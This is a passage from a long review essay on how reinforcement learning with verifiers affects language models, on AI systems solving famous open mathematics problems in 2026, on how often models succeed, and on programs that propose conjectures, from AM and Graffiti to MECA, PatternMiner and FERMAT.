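Training with a verifier initially raised the score on open-ended requests from 4.3 to about 30, probably because a raw base model can hardly answer a request and any training that rewards finished answers teaches it to. The score then stayed between 30 and 35 whichever prompts were used. Another group's model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3. With a reward model, the score kept rising as the prompts became more open-ended. The order of training also mattered. A model that had reached 61.2 through chat training fell to 52.2 after further training on mathematics with a verifier.

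All the methods performed about equally well in mathematics. Chat training, which used no reference answers, raised MATH500 scores as much as mathematics training did, and 1,000 chat prompts were enough for most of the gain. This fits Yue and colleagues' view that much of the improvement comes from bringing out what the base model can already do, because a few thousand chat requests can hardly have taught it new mathematics.

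The LLM judge was another open model, so Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash grade some of the answers again. Its scores were much lower but in the same order, with 21.9 for chat training with a reward model and 8.9 and 11.4 for the verifier runs. On a second test, the gap remained after a correction for length and formatting. Even so, a reward model trained on human preferences and a judge that imitates them are likely to score answers similarly, which favours the models trained on those preferences.

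These scores measure the quality of chat answers, not originality. Training with a reward model might even make a model less original if the reward model learned from people who preferred familiar answers.

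## The open problems AI solved in 2026, and who chose them

In the second half of 2026, AI systems and the people working with them solved more of the best-known open problems in mathematics than mathematicians had in the previous three decades. These results are the strongest argument for training on verifiable tasks, since mathematics is the subject where a verifier is easiest to build. Nobody outside the AI companies can say how much of the success came from RLVR and how much from better pretraining or running thousands of copies of a model at once. But if RLVR had narrowed the leading models as badly as some small ones, they would probably not have found proofs that people had failed to find for decades.

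### From May to November

These are five of the best-known results, with the people who posed the questions:

| Problem | Who posed it | Who solved it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (false) | Paul Erdős, 1946 | An OpenAI model, May |
| Does a non-sofic group exist? (yes) | Mikhail Gromov, 1999 | An OpenAI model, 1 August |
| Can the Navier–Stokes equations break down? (yes, under an outside force) | Clay Mathematics Institute, 2000, in its official form | About 10,000 OpenAI agents, 8 September |
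| Riemann hypothesis (true) | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude, 20 November |
| VP ≠ VNP (true) | Leslie Valiant, 1979 | Anthropic's and then OpenAI's models, 23 November |

Less famous conjectures were settled in between. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, records announcements on 23 and 30 July that two conjectures, 30 and 153 years old, are false. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results and estimated that finding them cost roughly $2,000 in tokens. One was the non-sofic group, a group that finite sets of permutations cannot approximate. Another concerned networks in which every line has one of k colours. OpenAI's model proved that the size at which a one-coloured triangle becomes unavoidable grows faster than exponentially in k. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers had worked on this problem and had not necessarily expected to see it solved in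 his lifetime.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof either that smooth flows always stay smooth or that they can break down, and its rules allowed a solver to add a smooth outside force. OpenAI's agents used such a force to prove that speeds can become infinite, working for 88 hours, or about a century of total agent time. Credit for the method is in dispute. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their own solution in November.

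Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in four pages and published the proof itself as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that controls how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

VP ≠ VNP concerns how many arithmetic operations a calculation needs. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a huge matrix quickly, and Valiant conjectured that no similarly fast method exists for the permanent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) that both companies released proofs, with versions for Lean.

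### How the unit distance construction works

Among n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points in a row, each one unit from the next, give n − 1 pairs. Erdős did better with a square grid. On a grid with spacing 1, the points (4, 7) and (8, 1) are both at distance √65 from the origin, because 16 + 49 = 64 + 1 = 65. Swapping coordinates and changing signs gives 16 such points, so every point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts these neighbours one unit away, which gives about 8n pairs.

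Some numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways than 65 is. With these, Erdős raised the count to about n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant. The exponent sinks towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. OpenAI's model found arrangements that do, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the exponent can be 1.014. The construction goes roughly like this:

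1. Treat the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. The primes 5 and 13 then split into factors: 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives, for example, 4 + 7i or 8 − i, both of length √65. Every further prime of this kind doubles the number of choices, and so the number of neighbours.
2. Each new prime is larger than the last, so the grid has to grow much faster than the number of neighbours. This is why Erdős's exponent sinks back towards 1.
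3. Replace the numbers a + bi with larger number systems, in which one small prime can split into hundreds of factors. A few small primes then supply an enormous number of choices.
4. A larger number system also needs more points, and in most families of systems this cancels the gain. But work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich in 1964 led to infinite families in which both the points and the neighbours multiply at a steady rate as the system grows. The number of neighbours is then a fixed power of the number of points.
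5. A point in such a system has many coordinates. Keep one of them, a complex number, and plot it on the plane. The neighbours land exactly one unit apart.

The first two steps are Erdős's own idea, and number theorists had known the families in step 4 for sixty years. The model connected those families to an elementary question about points in the plane and used them against a conjecture that most specialists believed. In Boden's terms this is combinational creativity. It also links separate fields, which Wolf called the mathematical counterpart of inventing Go, and the model found the link while answering a question it had been given.

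Other results are similar. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' first responses to a large release by OpenAI in October. Roman Sauer found his favourite trick in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions deeply creative. The trick replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in moving systems. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, with no category for new techniques.

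*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) describes the same pattern less flatteringly. Experts were often amazed at first, then realised that someone with the right expertise and the right small hint could have found the solution quite easily. Gowers tentatively attributes this to a model knowing a great deal of mathematics and being able to make a huge number of failed attempts. That may well describe the unit distance proof. But a hint that nobody thought of for 80 years is valuable, and many celebrated human proofs also look natural afterwards.

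### How often the models succeed

Famous results are weak evidence of how often a model fails. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) tried to avoid selecting only successes by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 through 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

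By djbinder's count, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This is relevant to the common suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can come from a long search that gives no insight into why a statement fails. In August, Gowers noted that most of the famous AI results up to then had been examples or counterexamples.

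Even this list cannot give a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the problems the companies attempted. For four other efforts, the number of problems attempted is known. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, in which language models write proofs and Lean accepts or rejects them, worked through two collections of open questions. On 6 October, OpenAI published what one model had solved out of about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarises that release. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) drew 200 recent mathematics papers at random, took one conjecture from each and simply asked OpenAI's models to prove or refute it. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested seven AI agents on problems that were still open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved.

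| Problems | Attempted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems (AlphaProof Nexus) | 353 | 9 solved (2.5%) |
| Conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences (AlphaProof Nexus) | 492 | 44 solved (8.9%) |
| OpenAI's October list (Leech and colleagues) | about 4,000 | 372 results (9%), some 234 of them full solutions (6%) |
| Random recent conjectures (Jenne and colleagues) | 200 | 125 proposed solutions, of which about 105 passed an LLM's review (52%) |
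| Recently solved problems, without web access (Yao and colleagues) | 40 | 0 to 7 solved, depending on the agent |

The highest rate came from the easiest questions. The conjectures in Jenne and colleagues' sample were mostly a few months old, and an attempt typically cost between 40 cents and two dollars. The team made up to three passes with successively stronger models, and the first pass produced 82 of the 125 proposed solutions. Many solutions were trivial. One model refuted a number theory conjecture with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another offered a graph with one vertex as a "literal counterexample". Among the counterexamples from the first two passes that survived review, about 60% were on a specialist's standard list of things to try, and the rest were standard constructions. Most of the surviving counterexamples from the third pass needed a choice that was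 not obvious.

No human expert checked these solutions, and the model that produced a counterexample also graded its novelty, so the figures are rough. Still, they suggest why counterexamples outnumbered proofs in this sample, 70 to 55, but not among the famous problems. Generations of mathematicians have already tested a famous conjecture against every standard example without refuting it.

The problems on OpenAI's October list are closer to what a working mathematician would call open problems. They included 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples. On average, each result took three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, far less than the Navier–Stokes proof, and 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. By the time Leech and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and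 repaired 14, and nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Yao and colleagues ran the most severe test, counting a solution only if two independent programs accepted it as a Lean proof. Without web access, the agents mostly solved the same three problems, which people had already settled with short constructions. With web access, the best agent solved 27, nearly always after downloading the published solution. Many agents stopped long before their time ran out. But the test probably understates what AI can do. To keep it fair, the team doesn't test a model on any problem that a model of the same lineage helped to solve. AI systems are credited with the key mathematics in 55 of the collection's 110 recently solved problems, and OpenAI's models account for 46 of those. When OpenAI's models are tested, the rule therefore excludes the problems they have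 shown they can solve.

AI can therefore solve very hard problems, but it is still likely to fail at any particular old and difficult one, just as people fail at most open problems.

### Who posed the problems

People posed every problem in both tables. This was bound to be true of the samples, because Yao and colleagues admitted a problem only if it had been a public research question before its solution, and Jenne and colleagues took conjectures stated in papers. If a model had come up with an excellent question of its own, these counts would not have included it.

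People also did much of the work of turning questions into solvable problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that AI's greatest mathematical successes, up to the summer, came on problems posed by Erdős. He left hundreds of them scattered through papers and talks, sometimes stated ambiguously. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collected them on a website and, according to Quanta, worked out the most sensible version of each, which is a modest kind of problem finding. Human mathematicians also decide which questions matter. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that Epoch relies on mathematicians' opinions to sort the open problems in its benchmark by significance.

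OpenAI's own researchers agree that their models have not taken over this work. Noam Brown has remarked that the company's model was not "posing interesting new conjectures". Sébastien Bubeck told The Washington Post that a mathematician solves a problem as part of a broader programme, and "these models don't have broader agendas". (Programs that propose conjectures do exist, but none of the five famous results began with one.)

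If skill at solving problems does lead to skill at posing them, it probably does so through the choice of intermediate statements on the way to a proof. Gowers calls the ability to sense which direction is promising a "nose", and in August he thought that ChatGPT did not quite have it. It often failed to answer his question but reported that it had reduced the question to a narrower, more precise one. This seemed promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress. He suspects that models can learn little of this ability from their training data, because published proofs leave out the false starts. A model that can follow a thousand bad leads also has little need to learn to avoid them.

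He suggests that training could reward a model for a solution but also penalise it for exploring too many dead ends or for taking the answer from the literature. Standard RLVR includes neither penalty. Computing the penalties would take little compute, but they might also discourage the unlikely approaches that hard problems need, much as rewarding research ideas that ran without crashing discouraged complicated ones.

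Jenne and colleagues found a small sign of models reformulating a question. When explaining a counterexample, the models sometimes included a paragraph headed "Scope", where they acknowledged that it refuted the conjecture exactly as stated. In these answers, they often also listed amendments that would rule the counterexample out. The researchers think that some of these amendments were what the people who posed the conjecture had meant. Repairing a careless statement is far from inventing a good one, but it is a routine part of refereeing, and the models did it without being asked.

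### The enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a biology discovery in which the AI seemed to have more choice over what to investigate. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. In a database search, agents have to choose which oddity among millions of sequences to examine more closely, and no verifier can determine the right choice. In early October the system's function was still unknown.

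The dispute that followed was partly about who made the discovery first. "Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy" (CNN, October 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. "Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?" (The New York Times, September 2026) reports Anthropic's response that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

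For problem finding, Mestre's suspicion about guidance matters more than the question of copying. If someone at Anthropic told the agents to look for relatives of CRISPR in a particular family of bacteria, then a person had the idea and the agents did a very large search. If the agents were told only to find something interesting, they picked out an unexplained oddity by themselves, as Ishino's group did when it first reported CRISPR's repeated sequences. The full instructions and a log of human interventions would mostly settle which of these happened. Such records are also missing in mathematics, where OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its 372 October results.

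Even with a favourable log, the value of the find would remain uncertain, as CRISPR's did for many years. Most unexplained sequences in DNA databases will never prove as useful as CRISPR, and only laboratory work can show whether this one will.

### What mathematicians want from a problem

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, the solution of a famous problem was a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. A company that treats famous problems as a benchmark can produce a solution without new ideas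 or the work that used to follow from them.

The declaration also says that years of training teach students to formulate new questions as well as produce answers, and that supervisors often choose problems for that purpose. If machines produce the answers, fewer people may learn to ask new questions. This concern would remain even if the models never posed questions.

In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about eleven, he attacked Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the gaps between successive cubes. He got nowhere, but when he later met difference sequences at school, he understood them far better for having discovered them himself. He disagrees with the letter about the goal of mathematics. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding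 in order to solve problems, and he does not want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before, for instance when they accepted a classification of finite simple groups that runs to thousands of pages. People may need to work in groups to interpret an AI's proof, as they already do with some human proofs.

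The Riemann proof will test these views. Nguyen's analogy holds if mathematicians can extract a few readable ideas from its 17 million lines of code. Otherwise, they will have learned little except that the hypothesis is true, which most of them already believed.

Terence Tao, one of the 25 medallists, has a separate worry about the supply of good open problems. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he writes that people are now mining them "in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has matured. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising directions to themselves, which would go against centuries of open practice.

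Tao's warning assumes that people will keep producing good problems more slowly than machines solve them. If models can be trained to find good problems, they would replenish the supply, and the warning would lose much of its force. It would still have some, because a problem's history is part of what makes it useful to a community, and thousands of new machine-generated conjectures would have no history.

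The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, writing that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compares this to Hardy asking Ramanujan who had wanted all those strange identities. The statement is also literally false, since mathematicians had posed the problems. Aaronson expects that people who understood the new ideas in the 372 papers could do many new things with them, and sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre. On that view, the papers are possible stepping stones that become actual ones only when somebody builds on them, as Sawin did with the unit distance construction.

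The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades among the physicists searching for gravitational waves, raises a deeper objection. He thinks a science advances through a community whose members invent new language as they talk and argue, and that a model trained on past texts can only use the language it was given. The mathematician David Bessis gives an example of how much new language can matter. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he recalls solving a classical conjecture about complex reflection groups with a definition from another of his preprints as the "magic ingredient". The theorem made his reputation, but he thinks the definitions were the better mathematics. They later grew into a 700-page book on the theory around them.

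Jenne and colleagues' data fit Collins's view so far. Their models' answers were full of lemmas and theorems but contained very few new definitions. Nobody had asked for definitions, though, and a short answer to a single conjecture rarely needs a new one. Collins's argument is also weaker for thousands of agents that work together for days and exchange notes than for a single chatbot, because such a group might invent its own terms. Nobody has yet studied closely whether those terms would mean anything to people.

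Few of these writers claim that the limits are permanent. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) cautions against relying on AI being inherently unable to pose problems or build theories. Gowers says people may keep an edge for a while in some problems "or other mathematical activities", which would include posing problems, but he won't say that language models will never do any given thing. He thinks they likely will, and probably quite soon. He would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, a question about avoiding patterns in high-dimensional grids. Its method was unlike anything he had thought of trying, and other mathematicians then did a flurry of work to find out what else it could do.

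## Programs that propose mathematical conjectures

Mathematics is a good place to test problem finding, because a conjecture can pass every mechanical check and still be worthless. For example, the statement that every even number ending in 318 is the sum of two primes is precise, probably new, almost certainly true, and apparently very hard to prove. But it is an arbitrary special case of Goldbach's conjecture, which covers every even number above 2, and nobody would want to work on it. A program could print thousands of such statements in a minute. Since the 1970s, researchers have been trying to write programs that leave them out.

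### AM, Graffiti and HR

Douglas Lenat wrote AM, short for "Automated Mathematician", as a doctoral project at Stanford in the mid-1970s. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 hand-written rules. Some rules made new concepts out of old ones. Others scored how interesting a concept was, and AM always worked on the task with the highest score. One rule was to examine extreme cases. When AM examined how many divisors numbers have, this rule led it to the numbers with exactly two, the primes. It later rediscovered Goldbach's conjecture.

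AM's reputation did not last. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's thesis did not match the program, and that some discoveries seemed to depend on special-purpose code that his general account left out. In the same year Lenat and John Seely Brown offered their own explanation of AM's success. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, whose basic operations resemble those of elementary mathematics, so a small random change to one meaningful concept often produced another. Further from AM's starting point, such changes no longer worked as well, and AM could not write new rules for the concepts it reached.

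Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz began at the University of Houston in the 1980s, was much narrower. It proposed inequalities between numerical properties of networks. Later versions kept a conjecture only if it held for every network in Graffiti's store and, for at least one of them, gave a sharper bound than all the conjectures kept so far. The second test excludes slices like the one about 318 with little computation, because a weaker form of an existing conjecture never improves on it. In 1988 Fan Chung proved one of Graffiti's conjectures, that the average distance between points in a connected network is at most the size of the largest set of points with no two directly linked. Fajtlowicz circulated the conjectures in a list called "Written on the Wall", and Paul Erdős was among those who worked on them.

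Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, went back to inventing concepts. Its hand-written rules favoured concepts that had short definitions, applied widely and had different examples from earlier concepts. HR came up with "refactorable" numbers, which are divisible by the number of divisors they have. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Colton then learned that two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990. He made a conjecture about how common they are, which Joshua Zelinsky proved in 2002 for all sufficiently large numbers.

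### MECA

Language models have now replaced most of the hand-written rules. Some recent programs write conjectures only as practice material for theorem provers, but others aim at research questions. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MECA*, describe a system that develops each conjecture together with part of its proof:

1. The system reads a collection of papers, finds the closest known result and proposes a definite advance on it, such as removing an assumption. A reviewing agent rejects restatements, direct corollaries and superficial variations. (It ought to reject the conjecture about 318.)
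2. The system fixes the object of study, the assumptions it may use and the simplifications that would make the problem too easy.
3. Explorer agents look for "mechanisms", which are arguments that establish one step towards proving or refuting the conjecture. They record what each mechanism needs, what it proves and what is still missing, and critic agents check the argument.
4. A judging agent looks at what the mechanisms prove together. If they prove nothing substantial, the search goes on. If they settle the conjecture, it is no longer an open problem and the system sets it aside. It moves forward only when they prove a real part and leave one to three definite gaps.
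5. A last agent, which has not seen any of this work, tries to prove or refute the statement directly.

One of the paper's examples concerns an optimisation method that depends on a chosen function. A short argument shows that if two such functions have nearly the same curvature within some region, the method takes nearly the same step with either one, provided that both steps end inside the region. The argument leaves open the precise question of whether they do.

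Long and colleagues tested whether MECA could arrive at results that people had already found. They chose 20 papers published after 2023, and for each one gave the system seven earlier papers, with names and telltale statements removed. An evaluator compared the best of up to three conjectures with the paper's main result and scored it out of 100. MECA averaged 69.0, and a simpler system that drafted a conjecture and revised it five times averaged 48.0. The gap is informative, but the 69 overstates MECA's ability to find problems, because someone who knew the answer chose the seven papers. A recent language model may also have had the 20 papers in its training data.

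In the second test, MECA produced 100 new conjectures, and an automated prover called QED worked on each for up to five hours. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 open. Long and colleagues judged that 44 of the open ones were sound but too hard for QED, and that the other ten had faults such as a missing assumption. They therefore count 90 of the 100 as usable. This standard covers a conjecture's clarity and difficulty but not whether anyone would care about the answer, so the statement about 318 would also pass.

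### PatternMiner

Many human conjectures begin as patterns in worked examples. Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *PatternMiner*, automate this route with a language-model agent that trains small models and studies what they have learned. They gave it broad questions from a survey by the combinatorialist Richard Stanley. One asks for the meaning of the Kronecker coefficients, whole numbers that belong to triples of partitions. (A partition is a way of writing a number as a sum, like 7 = 4 + 2 + 1.) The investigation went like this:

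1. The agent set a small prediction task, which was to tell from the three partitions whether their coefficient is zero, and computed many examples with mathematical software.
2. It trained a set of decision trees on these examples and checked which features the trees relied on. They relied mostly on the largest part of each partition.
3. It turned this into a condition that the largest parts must satisfy if the coefficient is not zero. Comparison with the literature showed that the condition was a known theorem.
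4. It guessed a similar condition on the two largest parts, and a search found a counterexample.
5. It looked at the zeros that the known theorem failed to explain. Many of them involved partitions of one particular shape, and following this up led to a second known result.

On the other four problems the agent proved new theorems, one of which settles two conjectures that other mathematicians had published earlier in the year. The results were judged by proof and a literature search, a much firmer standard than MECA's. Zeng and colleagues relied on Stanley's list as evidence that the questions were important.

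The agent did choose smaller questions within them. Zeng and colleagues had a Claude model count the agent's habits in the records, and the most common was changing the question, with 17 cases. In the Kronecker study, the agent first asked which coefficients are zero, then which are small, and then which of two is larger. This is a modest kind of problem finding, and it is obviously biased towards questions that the data can answer.

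The agent needed human help at one decisive point. It was studying a test that shows certain geometric counting numbers to be zero by looking at only some of the dimensions involved. It found a zero that the test missed unless it looked at five dimensions, then one that needed six, then one that needed seven, and so on. The agent had all the evidence it needed to ask the general question, but it kept collecting examples until the researchers told it to look for a construction that works at every size. It found one, which proved that no fixed number of dimensions is enough.

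The small models did contribute something. In one experiment, two agents each wrote a rule based on the same model's predictions, but one also saw what happened when the researchers altered the model's internal signals. That agent's rule worked on 214 of 249 new cases, while the other agent's worked on 174. The advantage over a plain language model is less certain, because the plain models got only one 15-minute attempt at each problem.

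### A graph of how theorems build on one another

Theorems often build on earlier ones in recognisable ways, such as by weakening an assumption or extending the result to a new setting. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) have an agent record these developments in a Theorem Evolution Graph. The agent starts from one paper, follows citations backwards and forwards, and notes down each relevant theorem's setting, assumptions and conclusion. When one theorem builds on another, the agent links them and describes what changed and what new idea the change needed. It then looks for a natural next step, checks that nobody has already taken it, and writes one conjecture.

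Their clearest example starts from a paper on Wythoff Nim, a game in which two players take counters from two piles. A player may take any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The paper proves that if someone relabels finitely many positions as won or lost, the losing positions far from the start still follow the old pattern, shifted by a whole number. Two agents tested whether this also holds for a wider family of games, and both found by computation that it does not. The agent without the graph went back to the original game, tested 406 alterations and proposed a refinement. The agent with the graph kept the failed idea on record. It found an older theorem, two citations away, in which the shifts are fractional, and conjectured a formula that covers both theorems and every game in the family.

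The researchers ran both kinds of agent on 30 papers. For each paper, three language models chose between the two conjectures, each seeing the pair in both orders. They preferred the graph agent's conjecture 50 times and the other 29 times, with 11 ties. But the three models' verdicts on the same pair are not independent, and if each paper counts only once, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). A mathematician who had written 12 of the 30 papers compared the conjectures for those 12 without knowing which agent had produced each one, and preferred the graph agent's for eight. The language models also found the graph agent's conjectures more significant, ambitious and insightful but much less plausible, preferring the other agent's 84 to 39 on that measure. Nobody has proved any of the conjectures.

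Of the three evaluations, only this one covered whether a conjecture was worth pursuing, and its results are opinions. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could train a model to choose these moves, but they note that rewarding provable conjectures would favour routine ones and rewarding ambition would favour implausible ones.

Programs can also use existing problems instead of inventing new ones. *The Problem Is the Problem* (2026), by Zeyu Zheng, Jeremy Avigad and others, describes a system that, according to Kambhamettu and colleagues, collects open problems from published papers and ranks them for models to attempt and experts to review. The paper argues that scaling up discovery depends on selecting problems well. The literature holds a very large stock of open problems, so this approach delays the shortage of good questions that Tao fears, but people still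 have to replenish the stock.

### The Birch test

The checks a computer can make are weak filters. Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, looked for problems that could reorganise a field. They reported that all 20 of their candidates passed three tests in the Lean proof checker: the statement was well formed, it did not follow immediately from a theorem in Lean's library, and a standard automatic tactic could not prove it. The conjecture about 318 would very probably pass all three tests as well.

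The number theorist Bryan Birch proposed a much stricter test, which Yang-Hui He and Mikhail Burtsev turned into three conditions (Das, 2026, *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*). The AI must make the discovery without human intervention, it must uncover a concrete mathematical structure, and the discovery must be important enough "to spark new research".

Das argues that existing conjecture generators fail the last two conditions, because their conjectures often reduce immediately to known problems. In one project, language models wrote 792 conjectures about soluble groups, a class of algebraic structures. About 420 were distinct, and only 40 of those survived a search for counterexamples. Another project produced more than 12,000 formal statements, of which about 3,700 were valid and could not be proved automatically. Das does not expect either set to lead to much research.

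Das's own system, HypothesiX, adds a reasoning layer to GPT-5. Das asked it for an inequality linking the primes to the twin primes, which are pairs two apart such as 11 and 13, and specified only that it should be "simple yet non-trivial". The system produced an inequality that uses a new function, B. To calculate B for the primes up to 100, one sorts them by the remainder they leave after division by 30. If the smaller member of a twin pair leaves 11, the larger leaves 13. Three primes leave 11 and three leave 13, so at most three twin pairs are of this type. Remainders 17 and 19 allow at most two more pairs, and 29 and 1 another two. B is the total, 7. HypothesiX's conjecture is that the number of twin pairs is never more than B + 2, and that the same is true with any other multiple of 6 that has no repeated prime factor in place of 30. There are eight twin pairs up to 100, which is within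 the limit of 9.

Das checked the conjecture up to a million for the divisors 30 and 210. It is much easier to settle than the parity problem, a famous barrier in the study of primes, though Das describes it as almost as hard. B is always at least the number of twin pairs that contain no prime factor of the divisor. Only two twin pairs contain a prime factor of 30 or 210, (3, 5) and (5, 7), which proves the conjecture for both divisors. For the divisor 2,310, which is 210 × 11, the pair (11, 13) is a third exception, and the conjecture is false because there are three twin pairs up to 13 while B is 0.

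The function may still be useful. Das uses it to sketch a new sieve (a method for estimating how many primes there are of a given kind) and to state four open problems, and argues that this satisfies Birch's third condition. But Das also built the system, so we don't yet know whether other mathematicians think the function is worth their time.

Das also proposes a numerical score for non-triviality. Das gave 18 well-known conjectures about primes marks from 1 to 10 on six features, such as the number of equivalent formulations, the strength of the methods a proof seems to need, and the number of results that assume the conjecture. A conjecture's score depends on how far its marks are from the group's average, with a correction for features whose marks tend to rise together. The Riemann hypothesis got 10 on every feature and scores 1, the maximum, by definition.

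The score is hard to trust for two reasons. First, it depends on distance from an average in either direction, so a conjecture with very poor marks can be as far from the average as one with excellent marks. Second, several of the six features measure a reputation that takes decades to build. A new conjecture cannot have any results that assume it, so the method estimates its marks from those of the famous conjectures with the most similar text and estimated profile. A worthless statement about primes can therefore get good marks because its wording resembles that of the twin prime conjecture.

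### Ratings of interest

Several of these systems use language models to judge what is interesting, which makes sense only if their judgments match people's. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) tested this on competition problems. They recruited 63 people online, who each spent at least a minute on each of ten problems before rating how interesting and how difficult it was from 0 to 100. They also surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and had 12 language models rate the same problems.

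The models' average ratings matched those of the online participants well, accounting for between 48% and 78% of the variation in the participants' averages, depending on the model. When the participants were split in half, one half's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. But answers varied far more from person to person than they did when one model answered repeatedly, and the models mostly gave different reasons from the Olympiad competitors for finding problems interesting.

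The models also nearly equated interest with difficulty. On average, a person's difficulty ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in their interest ratings, compared with 90% or more for reasoning models. We can't tell from the study whether RLVR caused this, although a model trained on problems of carefully chosen difficulty might well learn to do it. This would be a serious fault in a judge of conjectures, since it would favor the one about 318 just for being very difficult.

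Mishra and colleagues then had three models write competition problems, removed the invalid ones by hand and showed the rest to 30 new participants, who did not know where the problems came from. Average ratings were between 59 and 63, with no significant difference between the models, so language models can write problems that people enjoy. They are worse at identifying which problems people will enjoy. A model's agreement with people about human-written problems did not predict its agreement about model-written ones, and even the best model's ratings of the model-written problems correlated only weakly with people's (r = 0.34). A system that generates conjectures and filters them with a language model depends on the model's ability to identify good ones. The study covered school-level problems, and research mathematicians might differ from the models in other ways.

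George Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to learn a measure of how interesting mathematics is instead of relying on a model's judgment. *Can AI Learn What Makes Math Interesting?* summarises their work, which turns the task of AM and HR into a reinforcement learning problem. In their environment, called FERMAT, a program starts with a few symbols, such as zero, "the next number" and equality. At each step it combines what it has into a new definition or conjecture, choosing among hundreds of possible moves. It earns a reward of 1 whenever it reaches an item on a list of known concepts and statements. The list for number theory has 180 entries and runs up to Goldbach's conjecture.

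Such rewards come too rarely to learn from directly, so the researchers added a scoring program that rates every new item, and the system always makes the move with the highest score. A language model writes many versions of the scoring program, the system tries each one out, and the model writes new versions based on the most successful. In the researchers' own method, EvoAbstract, a second model also collects useful pieces of code into a library for later versions. FunSearch, an earlier method by Google DeepMind, works without such a library. The figures are the average number of listed items that a run rediscovered:

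| Method | From zero and "next number" | From basic arithmetic | In a finite number system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Best of HR's hand-written rules | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Best of 64 programs by GPT-4o | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

When the search started from arithmetic, the evolved rules found almost three times as many items as Colton's best rule. The library helped there but not in the other two settings, where it converged early and the new programs became too similar, a small case of diversity collapse.

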